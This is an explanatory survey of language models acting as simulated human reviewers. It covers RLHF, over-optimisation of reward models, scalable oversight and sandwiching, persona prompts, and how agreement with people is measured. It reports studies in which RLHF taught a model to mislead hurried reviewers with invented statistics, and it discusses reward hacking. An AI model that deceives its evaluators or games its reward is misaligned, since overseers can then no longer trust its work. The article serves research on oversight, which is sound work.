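# Language models as simulated human supervisors: how well they match people and what they can be used for

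## What is a simulated human supervisor, and why would anyone use one?

A simulated human supervisor, or simulated supervisor for short, is a language model set up to give the feedback a human reviewer would give on another model's output. AI developers rely heavily on such feedback. People rate, correct or approve chatbot answers, and developers use the results to judge how good a model is or to train its next version. Human review is slow and expensive, so since about 2022 researchers have been handing more and more of it to language models.

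Suppose a user asks a chatbot for the five most common causes of stress. One candidate answer names work, money, relationships, health and family in a single sentence. Another is a numbered list with some explanation under each item. A crowdworker, someone paid to do small tasks online, reads both and clicks on the better one. In *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) paid crowdworkers for about ten thousand such choices and also prompted language models to choose in their place. People and models both produce a single choice between two answers, so a training program built for human choices can use the model's without any change.

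The simulated person here is a reviewer. Other work simulates users, which is a different task with its own problems. *SimAI* (2026), for example, simulates vulnerable people talking to a chatbot so that researchers can find its safety failures.

### How human feedback trains a model

The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It begins with comparisons like the one about stress, typically tens of thousands of them. Developers use these to train a reward model, which learns to score outputs, because in the later stages of training the language model writes far more answers than any group of people could read. To build the reward model, they usually take a language model and replace its last layer with one that outputs a single number.

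Training then adjusts those numbers to predict the human choices. The usual way to turn scores into predicted choices is the Bradley–Terry formula. If two answers score r₀ and r₁, the predicted probability that a person prefers the second is exp(r₁) / (exp(r₀) + exp(r₁)). Equal scores give 50%, a one-point lead for the second answer gives 73%, and a two-point lead gives 88%.

In the last step, reinforcement learning, the model writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and training shifts the model towards answers that score well, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. So even ordinary RLHF takes most of its training signal from an imitation of people, as Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) pointed out in *Constitutional AI* when they proposed going further in this direction. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, list two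 assumptions behind the method, both of which can be false: that human raters recognise good performance, and that the reward model accurately represents what the raters prefer.

When they do, the usual symptom is over-optimisation, which means training so hard against an imperfect score that the score keeps rising while real quality stalls or falls. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Collecting enough human labels was too expensive, so they used a fixed "gold" reward model as the standard instead. They had it label 100,000 comparisons, trained other reward models on those labels, and then optimised against the trained models. The trained models' scores kept rising, while the gold score rose, peaked and then fell.

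For best-of-n sampling, where one draws n answers and keeps the top-scoring one, the gold score followed a simple curve:

R(d) = d(α − βd)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the optimised model's output probabilities have moved from the original's, and α and β depend on things like the size of the reward model and the amount of data it was trained on. The curve is a parabola, with quality peaking at d = α/2β and all the gains gone by d = α/β. Gao and colleagues chose this form from data with n up to 1,000 and then tested it with n up to 60,000. Under reinforcement learning the curve was d(α − β log d), which also rises and falls, but falls more slowly. More comparisons generally helped, and reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 were hardly better than chance. A stand-in for humans supplied all the labels in this experiment, which is one of the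 most influential measurements of what goes wrong with human feedback.

This rise and fall isn't inevitable. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives a counterexample: a score that is too high by the same amount for every answer does no harm, because it still ranks the answers correctly. An error does harm when it favours something that training can produce more of. Length is a likely example. Dubois and colleagues found that their crowdworkers liked longer answers, and that picking the best of 16 answers by reward-model score raised the average length from 278 characters to 570. Some of the extra text was presumably useful, but a reward model that has learned to favour length can't separate the useful part from the rest. Retraining the reward model on new human feedback slows the problem, but each round needs more labels and, according to the survey *Reward Hacking in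 the Era of Large Models* (2026), brings a smaller gain.

### Three aims that people mix up

A researcher who puts a language model in the reviewer's chair could be after any of three things:

- (a) predicting what people would say;
- (b) getting a better verdict than people would give;
- (c) filling the role of a weaker or stronger party in an experiment.

The three differ when most people are wrong. On easy questions they rarely do, because a sensible model and a sensible person give the same answer.

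Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, produced this situation. Reviewers had three minutes to answer a two-option question about a long passage, and they could see a model's answer and supporting argument. The researchers compared one fairly small model before and after RLHF. Training barely changed how often the model was right, but reviewers believed its wrong answers more often. When training used a general-purpose reward model, they accepted 46.7% of wrong answers before training and 70.2% after. The effect was widespread, with 76% of reviewers making more errors on the trained version. In one case the model defended a wrong answer about open-access publishing with invented economic statistics, and the reviewer commented, "Agree! statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct."

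Let x be the question, y₀ the right option, y₁ the wrong option that the model argued for, and z the reviewer's pick, which is 0 or 1. Following Dubois and colleagues, we write p_human(z | x, y₀, y₁) for the probability that a human reviewer picks z, and p_sim(z | x, y₀, y₁) for the same probability when a language model does the picking. p_human is a distribution because people disagree with one another, and because the same person may choose differently on another day. It also depends on who the reviewers are and the conditions they work under, so reviewers with three minutes have a different p_human from reviewers with a free afternoon.

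Suppose 70% of hurried reviewers pick the wrong answer, so that p_human(1 | x, y₀, y₁) = 0.7. A simulator meant to predict them should also pick it 70% of the time, so the ideal p_sim is 0.7. Such a simulator is judged by its fidelity, meaning how closely its feedback matches that of the people it represents, including their errors and disagreements.

If the aim is a better verdict, the ideal is 0. A language model used this way is called an AI judge. It is asked for the best verdict it can give, whether or not a person would agree. Because it is scored on accuracy against a known right answer, a perfect AI judge would simulate these reviewers very poorly.

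How often a simulated supervisor should be fooled depends on its role. Someone testing whether a warning label helps hurried readers needs one that is fooled about as often as those readers are. Someone who needs an expert to mark the results wants one that is never fooled. In other experiments, the simulated supervisor only has to be less knowledgeable than the model it supervises, so it may not matter much whether it behaves like any real group of people.

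Wen and colleagues also encountered the gap between fidelity and accuracy in practice. In a second task, reviewers checked computer programs, and there was too little human data to train a reward model. The researchers saw that most reviewers wrote a couple of simple tests, so they built a reward that approved any program passing the two easiest tests available. This reward predicted human verdicts better than the programs' actual correctness did, with a correlation of 0.59 compared with 0.49. Two humans' verdicts correlated with each other at 0.63.

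*A Systematic Comparison of Syllogistic Reasoning in Humans and Language Models* (2023) suggests that accuracy matters more than human-likeness for most applications, with modelling human thought as a notable exception. Simulated supervision is plausibly another. In the same study, models reasoned correctly on some syllogisms where people do very badly. That accuracy is useful in an AI judge but a problem in a simulator, which needs to reproduce people's mistakes.

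### Where the idea came from

Simulated supervisors predate chatbots. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) trained agents on simulated tasks using people's choices between clips one or two seconds long. For comparison, it also used a "synthetic oracle", a few lines of logic that always preferred the clip with the higher true reward. This works only when the true reward is available, and nobody has a formula for how good an answer about stress is.

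Language models removed that obstacle, and three projects from 2022 and 2023 set the pattern for later work. The models they used are now several generations old.

Bai and colleagues at Anthropic published Constitutional AI in December 2022. They wrote roughly ten principles, showed a language model two answers to a provocative prompt, and asked which was better according to one of the principles. These AI comparisons replaced all the human labels for harmlessness, while the helpfulness labels still came from people. The method served aim (b), reaching better verdicts than crowdworkers rather than predicting theirs. In Anthropic's earlier work, crowdworkers had rewarded evasive answers to harmful requests, and the assistant had become evasive as a result. One of the stated reasons for the new method was to fix this.

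Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, then compared the two sources of feedback directly (RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback). They trained one summariser on human preferences and another on preferences from Google's PaLM 2 model, and human evaluators liked the two equally. On harmless dialogue, evaluators rated 88% of the AI-trained model's answers harmless, against 76% for the human-trained one. Lee and colleagues tuned their prompts for agreement with human labels, which is aim (a), but judged success by the quality of the trained model instead. The results are good evidence that AI labels can train a good model on these tasks, but weaker evidence that the labels resemble human ones, because two quite different sets of labels could train equally popular models.

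AlpacaFarm, also from 2023, made resemblance to people the goal itself, and even added random noise to the model's choices because people are inconsistent.

All three uses continue today. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes how AI feedback has spread from preference labels to evaluation and scoring against written rubrics. The experiments in *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026) use a "human feedback simulator". For each pair of answers, a large reward model trained on real human choices gives the Bradley–Terry probability that one is preferred to the other, and the simulator picks an answer at random according to that probability. In *PERSONAJUDGE*, He, Qi and colleagues (2026) try to predict the judgements of one evaluator at a time by including examples of that person's past judgements in the prompt.

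### Scalable oversight and sandwiching

Much of the interest from safety researchers comes from aim (c), particularly from the problem that RLHF needs reviewers who can tell good work from bad, which gets harder as models get better. Scalable oversight methods are meant to let a weaker supervisor reliably judge a stronger AI system. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), the term was mostly about making the most of limited human attention. Later writers put more weight on the supervisor's ability. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) argues that people can give poor feedback on hard tasks even with perfect information and plenty of time.

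Such a method is hard to test because a supervisor who can't judge the system's work also can't tell whether the supervision succeeded. Sandwiching, which the researcher Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021, gets around this by testing oversight with a supervisor weaker than the model, then checking the result against a stronger expert's judgment or an answer key. In Cotra's example, people with no medical training try to get reliable medical advice from a language model trained on a great deal of both medical research and nonsense. They may not consult a doctor or a textbook. When they think they have succeeded, doctors grade the result.

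Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, ran a simplified version of sandwiching with answer keys in place of the experts. Participants answered hard multiple-choice questions and could chat with an unreliable AI assistant. They beat the assistant's own score by about ten percentage points, and their own unaided scores by up to 36. The study had only five people per task, and the researchers excluded one person from each group for being too good. Sandwiching needs participants who do worse than the model on their own, but on the exam questions the excluded person scored 84% without help, against 57% for the others, and also beat the model.

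### What simulation offers

In principle, a language model in the weaker role would avoid that difficulty because the experimenter can choose how weak it is, by using a smaller model, hiding the passage from it, or telling it to answer as a layperson. Earlier simulated supervisors also had adjustable skill. The synthetic reviewer in *Accelerating the Learning of TAMER with Counterfactual Explanations* (2021), for example, had settings for how often it gave feedback and how much of that feedback was random. Being able to adjust a judge's skill makes simulated judges appealing for research on debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a judge picks one. However, a deliberately weakened model may not make the same mistakes as a person with similar limitations.

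The most obvious reason to use a simulated supervisor is that it is cheaper than a human one. Dubois and colleagues paid about $300 per thousand human comparisons and $12 per thousand simulated ones, and Lee and colleagues estimated that simulation was more than ten times cheaper. Those are 2023 prices for quick judgements. Careful human reviewing costs much more. Wen and colleagues paid $1.50 to $3 for each three-minute verdict and up to $9 for reviewing a program, and their study took 150 hours of human time.

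Simulated supervisors are also faster than people, which makes some otherwise impractical experiments feasible. He et al. collected 4,200 human judgements and then ran 161,280 simulated ones, trying 64 different set-ups on every test item, which no one would ask human annotators to do.

A less obvious advantage is repeatability. A person who has seen a question once can't see it fresh again, which is why Wen and colleagues never showed a reviewer the same question twice. A language model with fixed weights keeps no memory between runs, so a researcher can change one detail of the procedure and repeat it with the same simulated reviewer. This works only if the model stays unchanged, and He and colleagues cite evidence that commercial models' behaviour drifts as their providers update them.

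Finally, a simulated reviewer can spare people from reading vile material. In the older way of training a model to be harmless, crowdworkers baited it into saying harmful things and then compared its answers. Constitutional AI removed those human comparisons, though many of its prompts still came from crowdworkers' earlier baiting.

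## How is a language model made to play a human reviewer?

Researchers usually give a general-purpose chatbot a prompt that describes the reviewer and includes the material to judge. Here is a made-up example in which the reviewer is hurried, has no medical training, and has to choose between two answers to the question "Will antibiotics help my cold?"

> 1. Read the question and the two answers below, then choose the better answer.
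> 2. Here are three choices this reviewer made earlier: [examples].
> 3. You are a 34-year-old shop manager with no medical training. You review AI answers for extra money.
> 4. You have always believed that antibiotics clear up a bad cold.
> 5. You have one minute and cannot look anything up.
> 6. Write a sentence or two about the answers, then finish with "A" or "B".

### Instructions and examples

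Line 1 is the instruction a human rater would get. A human rater also brings personal experience, a mood and some idea of what the job is for, so copying the instruction word for word may not make the comparison fair. The model has to fill in whatever the prompt leaves out, because simulated participants are "created on the fly", as *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior* (Gui and Toubia, 2023) puts it. For example, "better" could mean more accurate or just more reassuring, and a chatbot probably favours accuracy more than a shop manager would.

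The examples in line 2 show how one person applies the instruction. PERSONAJUDGE uses such examples to imitate individual evaluators. Examples also help the model judge how strongly to apply an instruction. In *RealUserSim* (2026), Zhu, Tan and colleagues imitated the way real people write to chatbots. They found that style instructions alone could produce a caricature, while quotations from the person's own messages showed the model how pronounced the style should be.

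The main danger with examples is leakage, where an example taken from the test item gives away the answer. Zhu and colleagues had to remove examples in 530 of their 600 test conversations for this reason. *TRACER* (2026) simulates conversations in which a business hopes the user will leave contact details. It builds its profiles from only the early part of each conversation and masks the outcome.

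### Persona, belief and ignorance

Line 3 is a persona prompt, an instruction to answer as a person with a given background, set of beliefs or level of knowledge. Age and occupation are easy to specify but are weak predictors of how someone will judge an answer. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-based Human Simulations Have Not Yet Been Reliable*, cite a finding that personas accounted for less than 10% of the variance in human annotations.

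Emotional or behavioural descriptions have a stronger effect, but it varies between models. When Zhu and colleagues gave several models the instruction "You are extremely distraught", Llama 3 70B wrote stage directions about sobbing and choking back tears, while GPT-4o wrote, "I'm really upset right now." The behaviour of a "hurried" reviewer could vary as much between models.

Line 4 gives the reviewer a specific false belief. Some debate experiments also assign beliefs to their simulated judges, but a model may not keep the belief it is given. *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?* (2026) assigned models a student's misconception and found that feedback aimed at the misconception changed their answers barely more than control feedback did. The models tended to drop the assigned belief and solve the problem again from their own knowledge. Our shop manager might similarly drop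 the belief about antibiotics as soon as one answer mentions that viruses cause colds, though many real people would keep it.

Line 5 is meant to limit what the reviewer can find out, but the model still processes every word of both answers. Leaving out half the text is a more reliable way to imitate a reviewer who skipped half of it. When the information has to stay in the prompt, its label matters. *MUSE* (2026) gives the example of a simulated lawyer who once recovered 20,000 yuan in unpaid wages for a friend. The first version of the profile listed this as background, so the simulator would probably have mentioned it in its first message, earlier than the real lawyer did. The revised profile labelled it as hidden context and laid out the stages of the conversation.

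### Why ask for words instead of a number?

Line 6 sets the output format. A bare choice between A and B is the easiest to use in training. Scores carry more information, but asking a model directly for a score often gives poor results. Written critiques show what the reviewer noticed.

*LLMs Reproduce Human Purchase Intent via Semantic Similarity Elicitation of Likert Ratings* (Maier, Rismal and colleagues, 2025) compared simulated shoppers with 9,300 human responses from 57 surveys about personal care products. Respondents rated how likely they were to buy a product on a scale from 1 to 5. Most people answered 4 or 5, while the models mostly answered 3 and almost never used 1 or 5. Pushing the models towards the upper end of the scale made the spread of answers more realistic but the ranking of products worse.

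So the researchers asked for a short written reaction and converted it into a rating afterwards. They wrote a reference statement for each point on the scale, then turned the reaction and the statements into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. The probability of each rating r was proportional to the similarity between the two:

p(r) ∝ cos(reaction, statement r)

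The result is a distribution over all five ratings, which suits a comment like "I might try it if it were cheaper" better than a single number does. A simpler alternative was to have a second copy of the model read the reaction and choose a rating. With GPT-4o, the three methods compared as follows:

| Method | Similarity to the human distribution (1 = identical) | Product ranking, as a share of the best achievable correlation |
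|---|---|---|
| Ask for a number | 0.26 | 80% |
| Written reaction, rated by a second copy | 0.72 | 85% |
| Written reaction, compared with reference statements | 0.88 | 90% |

The "best achievable" correlation is the one between two random halves of the human panel. These results come from one kind of product and two older models, and they depend on well-chosen reference statements (the researchers averaged over six sets). The problem mostly affects scores, because a choice between A and B has no middle option. In our prompt, asking for a comment first may also make the model more careful than someone with one minute to spare, because it has to write out reasons.

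Maier and colleagues also tried leaving out the demographic details. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, the distribution of ratings then matched the human one even better, at 0.91, but the ranking score fell from 92% to 50%. The average human rating was close to 4 for every product, so a simulator could match the distribution by rating everything highly, while giving almost no information about which products people preferred. Personas evidently helped the model rank the products, even though they explained so little in the annotation study.

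### Where does disagreement come from?

A single prompt describes one reviewer, but real reviewers disagree. The easiest way to add variation is to run the same prompt several times, which can produce different verdicts because language models pick each word partly at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the picks are, but changing it may not help much. Maier and colleagues saw little difference between temperatures of 0.5 and 1.5.

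Researchers can also vary the reviewer by using several prompts or models, as AlpacaFarm did with its pool of simulated annotators. They can draw personas from a collection of real people's profiles, but the mix of people in the collection then determines what counts as typical. Zhu and colleagues' profiles, for example, come from chatbot users who are disproportionately young and educated. *CUEing User Simulators* (2026) describes a method that learns a continuous representation of users and samples new ones from it, so it isn't limited to the people in the collection.

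Finally, one can flip some of the verdicts at random. This can produce the right overall amount of disagreement, but it spreads the errors evenly across easy and hard questions. People make more mistakes on the hard ones, and they often make the same mistakes as each other.

### Training on real people

Chatbots prompted to play a human are at a disadvantage because developers have trained them to be helpful assistants. In *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) had chatbots play a user who asks a multiple-choice question. The assistant replied that it wasn't sure and asked the user for the answer. The simulated user slipped back into the assistant's role and supplied an answer in roughly 20% to 60% of conversations, depending on the model. Models that were better assistants were not reliably better at playing users.

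The most direct alternative is to fine-tune a model on human judgements, which means training it further on examples of questions, answers and the verdicts people gave. A reward model is already a simulator of this kind. Such simulators can only be as specific as their data, so simulating hurried reviewers requires verdicts from hurried reviewers.

Far more conversations than verdicts are available for training. Naous and colleagues trained their model, UserLM, on about 344,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of real chats with ChatGPT. Chatbots normally learn to write the assistant's messages, but UserLM learned to write the user's, given a short summary of what the user wanted and the conversation so far. It also learned to produce a marker that ends the conversation after the assistant's last message. Starting from a base model, which has only learned to predict text,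 worked better than starting from a finished chatbot.

Naous and colleagues suggest that such models could become more realistic judges, but didn't test this. A user's next message often implies a judgment of the last answer ("no, shorter"), but many users who get a wrong answer believe it and leave.

A model trained to imitate what people write can also get their opinions wrong. *HumanLM* (Wu, Choi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who disagrees with a policy and uses a lot of emojis. A model trained to reproduce that person's comments may copy the emojis but get the opinion wrong. In the paper's tests, models trained this way matched people's tone well but frequently took the opposite side.

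HumanLM therefore learns to describe the person's state of mind (belief, goal, value, stance, emotion and communication style) as well as to write the reply. During training, another language model scores how well each description fits the person's actual reply, and reinforcement learning favours the descriptions that score well. This seems closer to what a simulated reviewer needs, since a verdict depends more on belief and stance than on emojis. The main weakness is that the scoring model's errors in judging people become part of the training signal.

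RealUserSim also relies on prompting, but it takes its personas from data. Zhu and colleagues had GPT-4o write 7,275 user profiles from WildChat conversations. Each profile contains quotations from the user and up to 15 instructions, such as to use "hmm" when hesitating. In the simulation prompt, a task description determines what the user says and the profile determines how they say it. The profiles improved the match with real users on style and temperament but not on technical knowledge, where the match was 93.3% without profiles and 93.2% with them. A reviewer built this way might therefore write like a person but find the same faults the model would have found without a profile.

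### The model still knows the answer

Telling a model that it has no medical training doesn't remove its medical knowledge. Balog and Bakken (2026), in *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough*, measured how much this matters using reading tests taken by 2,359 Norwegian pupils. They told six models to answer as a typical 10- or 11-year-old, and added that the student might not always answer correctly. The pupils got 69% of the questions right. The models got between 96% and 98%, and the more capable models were generally less realistic. Random guessing, which got 38% right, produced a spread of individual scores closer to the pupils' than any model did.

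Balog and Bakken did better by restricting what the model could work with. The model first extracts a limited number of statements from the text, as a stand-in for a child's working memory, and then answers from those statements alone. This narrowed the gap for several models, but it relies on the answer being in the text, and a model can answer the antibiotics question from its training instead.

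*Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) proposes adding a second model that estimates how likely the simulated person is to know a given fact and, with that probability, accepts a reply that uses it. If the second model estimated that 30% of shop managers know that antibiotics don't work on colds, it would accept about 30% of the replies that use this fact, but someone would still have to check the estimate.

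Asking a simulated person what it knows is a poor check on whether the model is using knowledge the person shouldn't have. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Ignore What They Know?*, paired obscure real items with invented lookalikes, such as psyllium husk (a fibre supplement) with "Psyllyer humb", and told models that the persona had never heard of the item. Two models were asked directly whether they knew the real items, and neither claimed to in any of 96 questions. But in a separate experiment with five recent models, real items with a good record still scored 0.32 points higher than their lookalikes on a seven-point scale.

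The model did not succeed in playing ignorant about real items with a bad record, even though the average difference between their scores and those of their lookalikes was close to zero. Household chemicals scored 0.57 points below their lookalikes on a question about hazards, while brands scored 0.63 points above theirs on a question about buying, so the two effects largely cancelled out.

These differences are modest, and some of them may arise because real names sound more real, which could sway an uninformed person too. There were no human raters for comparison. Still, a simulated reviewer could claim to know nothing about a subject and yet be influenced by what it knows, which is a problem for any experiment that needs an uninformed judge.

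### Changing one detail can change the person

Another problem is that changing one detail in a prompt can also change what the model assumes about details the prompt leaves out. Gui and Toubia asked GPT-4o mini about 40 supermarket products, each at 11 prices from zero to twice the usual price. When they raised the current price, the model also assumed that the customer had paid more last time, that competing products cost more and that the product had longer until its expiry date. In a real experiment, changing the price tag wouldn't change any of these. The simulated customers were most likely to buy at mid-range prices, whereas about a thousand real people became steadily less likely to buy as the price rose.

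Lin, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Intervention*, argue that this is a general problem with simulated experiments. Their example is a simulated 30-year-old man who talks to one of two AI health coaches. One coach discusses exercise in technical terms and the other keeps it general. The argument goes like this:

1. "A 30-year-old man" fits a great many people. The prompt fixes his age and sex but leaves his fitness, income and temperament open.
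2. The model fills these in from everything it has read so far, including the coach's messages.
3. In the model's training data, people and situations go together. Men who have technical conversations about exercise are more often serious athletes, so the technical coach tends to bring out an athlete and the general coach a less active man.
4. In a real randomised trial, the man's fitness is settled before anyone assigns him a coach, so both coaches get a similar mix of men. In the simulation, the choice of coach changes the mix.
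5. The difference in ratings therefore combines the effect of the coach with the difference between the men.

In symbols, let L be the details in the prompt, X all of the person's traits, and A the coach. A randomised trial averages the ratings over P(X | L), which is the same for both coaches. The simulation averages them over P(X | A, L), which may not be. This gives

observed difference = true effect + selection bias

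Suppose athletes rate both coaches 5 out of 10, while less active men rate both 7. In a real trial with equal numbers of each group, both coaches would average 6. Now suppose the model plays an athlete 80% of the time with the technical coach and 20% of the time with the general one. The technical coach would then average 5.4 and the general coach 6.6, a difference of 1.2 points, even though each group rates the two coaches equally.

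The same thing could happen with simulated reviewers. Someone might use a model to test whether a technical explanation helps non-experts catch errors. If the explanation leads the model to simulate a more technical reader, the model will catch more errors even if the explanation wouldn't help real non-experts.

Lin and colleagues tested for this problem by asking simulated people about things the experiment couldn't have changed, such as their race and citizenship. In one experiment, simulated survey respondents first read one of two leading statements about border security. In others, simulated users talked to an assistant that either praised or criticized a book or film. Across six models, the answers generally differed between the two versions, though by widely varying amounts. Two older, smaller models showed very little difference in the film experiment, possibly because they were worse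 at inferring who would be having such a conversation.

Checking race is more informative than checking politics, because a leading statement could change how a real person describes their politics but not their race. Chance also produces some difference in small samples, even when nothing is wrong.

The proposed remedy is to add more detail to the persona. The researchers ask the simulated person further questions under both versions, pick one set of answers at random, add it to the persona and run both versions again. In the survey experiment, adding region, income, education and marital status made the mismatch worse for several models. Questions closer to the topic, such as whether the person worked in an industry that employs many immigrants, usually reduced it. The estimated effects changed at first and then stabilized, but this shows only that the two simulated groups had become more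 alike, and both could still differ from real people.

Gui and Toubia are warier of adding details. Mentioning a competitor's price stops the model from inventing one, but it also draws the model's attention to something many shoppers ignore. They recommend describing the experiment to the model instead, including which detail varies. This improved the results for every model they tested. Researchers normally avoid telling human participants this much, because people may change their behaviour once they know what a study is about. Wang and colleagues warn that language models can do this too. A simulated reviewer told that the study is about catching errors may start looking for them.

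## How is agreement with human judgement measured, and how high is it?

A simulated reviewer may not behave like the person described in its prompt, so researchers have real people judge some of the same outputs, then compare their verdicts with the simulator's. Researchers can make this comparison in several ways, and a simulator can do well on one and badly on another.

### Raw agreement and kappa

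Raw agreement is the percentage of outputs on which two verdicts match. It can be high just because one verdict is much more common. Suppose two reviewers check 200 outputs. Each approves 180 of them (90%), and they give the same verdict on 170 (85%). If each had approved 90% at random, they would both approve 81% of the outputs and both reject 1%, so they would still agree on 82%.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance, then

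κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here kappa is (0.85 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.17. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and a negative value means agreement worse than chance. Kappa is low here because the reviewers mostly rejected different outputs. Each rejected 20, but only five of those were the same.

Kappa can also be misleadingly low when nearly every item has the same label. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), three people checked whether particular steps appeared in models' legal reasoning. They agreed 97% of the time, but kappa was only 0.14. Nearly every step was present, so there were too few missing steps to show whether the annotators could spot them.

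*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) compared 21 AI judges with human labels on MT-Bench, a widely used set of chatbot comparisons. Raw agreement ranged from 79% to 85%, and kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, ranged from 0.38 to 0.51. Chance explains only part of this gap, although the paper attributes the gap to it. If the three verdicts (A, B or tie) were equally common, random agreement would be about a third, and 85% agreement would give a kappa of about 0.78. Ties probably explain much of the rest, because the percentages leave out every comparison that people called a tie, while the kappas apparently include them.

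Researchers often use Krippendorff's alpha for rating scales and larger groups of raters. It is interpreted much like kappa, but it can treat a disagreement between 4 and 5 as smaller than one between 1 and 4.

### Scores and rankings

Correlation measures whether two sets of scores rise and fall together. If a judge scored everything one point lower than people did, the correlation would still be perfect, so correlation can't detect a judge that is too harsh or too lenient.

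Sternlicht, Gera and colleagues (2025), in *Debatable Intelligence*, found this pattern in ratings of debate speeches. They used 631 speeches by human debaters and older computer systems. Fifteen people had rated each speech from 1 to 5, and 23 language models, all now superseded, did the same. The stronger models ranked the speeches roughly as people did but gave lower scores. Qwen2.5-72B gave speeches written by GPT-2 about 1.5 on average, almost two points less than people did. A simulated supervisor that approved only speeches it scored 3 or higher would therefore reject many that people would accept.

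The choice of measure also affected which model looked better. Llama 3.1 8B had a higher kappa than Llama 3.1 70B, probably because its scores had a spread more like that of human scores, but the 70B model ranked the speeches better.

Often the aim is to learn which of two AI systems is better, and here high agreement on individual outputs can be surprisingly unhelpful. Suppose people and two AI judges each check 100 outputs from system A and 100 from system B:

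| | A's outputs approved | B's outputs approved | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 80 | 75 | – |
| Judge 1 | 80 | 85 | 95% |
| Judge 2 | 80 | 75 | 80% |

Judge 1 makes only ten mistakes, but all ten are approvals of bad outputs from B, so B wins. Judge 2 makes 40 mistakes, but it wrongly approves ten outputs and wrongly rejects ten for each system, so its mistakes cancel out and A stays ahead.

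*Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025) reports that human labels favoured a group of "oracle" search systems over systems that use language models to rank results. Language-model judges instead placed all the language-model systems above the oracles.

To catch such errors, researchers can compare whole rankings using Kendall's tau. If there are no ties, tau is the number of pairs of systems that people and the judge put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. A high tau may just mean that most of the systems were easy to tell apart. In the search study, the judge that was best at ranking the oracles still failed to find significant differences between some pairs of strong systems.

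Adding more judges may not help either. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) found that different judges tended to disagree with the human vote on the same comparisons, and that a majority vote of five judges was no better than the best single judge.

### When people disagree

Raw agreement, the share of cases in which a model and a randomly chosen reviewer make the same choice, can be higher for a model that simulates reviewers less faithfully. Suppose 60% of reviewers prefer answer A and 40% prefer B. A model that always picks A agrees with a random reviewer 60% of the time. A model that picks A 60% of the time, as reviewers do, agrees only 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4).

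Majority-vote labels make this worse, because the label is "A" whether most people or everyone preferred A. The model that always picks A now scores 100%, while the faithful simulator scores 60%.

A better approach for simulators is to compare the whole spread of opinions on each question. One common measure is the Jensen–Shannon divergence. If P is the human distribution, Q is the simulator's, and M is the average of the two, then

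JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P ‖ M) + ½ KL(Q ‖ M)

where KL is the divergence that also appeared in the over-optimisation curve. With logarithms to base 2, the result is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. The faithful simulator scores 0 in this example, and the one that always picks A scores about 0.24. The comparison has to be made question by question, since a model that approved outputs at random, at the human rate, would match the overall spread perfectly. It also needs many human answers per question, which is expensive.

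### The human ceiling

Because people also disagree with each other, a score is usually compared with the human ceiling, the rate at which human reviewers agree with one another. AlpacaFarm's simulated annotators agreed with people 65% of the time, close to the 66% rate at which people agreed with each other.

A judge can exceed this "ceiling". In *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (2026), two graduate students and GPT-4.1 rated 100 model responses from 1 (strongly reject) to 5 (strongly endorse). The students gave the same rating 56% of the time, while GPT-4.1 matched one student 80% of the time and the other 62%. This is what one would expect from a judge with less random error than a person, though it needn't mean that GPT-4.1 understood the responses better. For example, if two people each answer 80% of yes-or-no questions correctly and their mistakes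 are independent, they agree with each other on 68% of the questions, while a judge that is always right agrees with each of them on 80%.

Agreeing with people as well as they agree with each other doesn't show that a model judge makes human-like mistakes. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) used Llama 3.3 70B to classify what happens to a chatbot's claim when a user disputes it. The model's kappa with a human expert was 0.52, close to the 0.54 between two human coders. But when both coders chose the same one of four categories, the model chose it only 44.9% of the time. With just two categories, keeping or dropping the claim, the figure rose to 85.2%.

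The human ceiling also has to be measured in the same way as the model's agreement. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed a study in which nine students rated the readability of 124 pieces of code. Mistral Large's alpha with the students' median rating was 0.28, while the students' alpha with one another was 0.23, so the model appeared to do better than the students. But a median is easier to agree with than a single person because it smooths out individual quirks. Comparing each student with the median of the other eight raised the students' alpha to 0.40, above the model's 0.28.

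Measuring agreement only on items on which people disagree can also make a model look better than human raters. On code summaries to which three human raters had all given different content scores, GPT-4-turbo's alpha with the median human score was 0.41 to 0.45, while the raters' alpha with one another was about zero. But selecting summaries because the raters disagreed guaranteed that the raters' alpha would be low. The researchers then put one human rater in the model's place and selected the summaries on which the other two disagreed. That rater had a similar apparent advantage, and GPT-4-turbo's was smaller when tested the same way.

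### The alternative annotator test

Even with a fair ceiling, someone has to decide how close is close enough. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, proposed a test that gives a yes-or-no answer. It needs at least three people, typically labelling 50 to 100 items, and works as follows for multiple-choice labels:

1. Leave one person out.
2. For each item, find the share of the remaining people who gave the same answer as the model, and the share who gave the same answer as the person left out.
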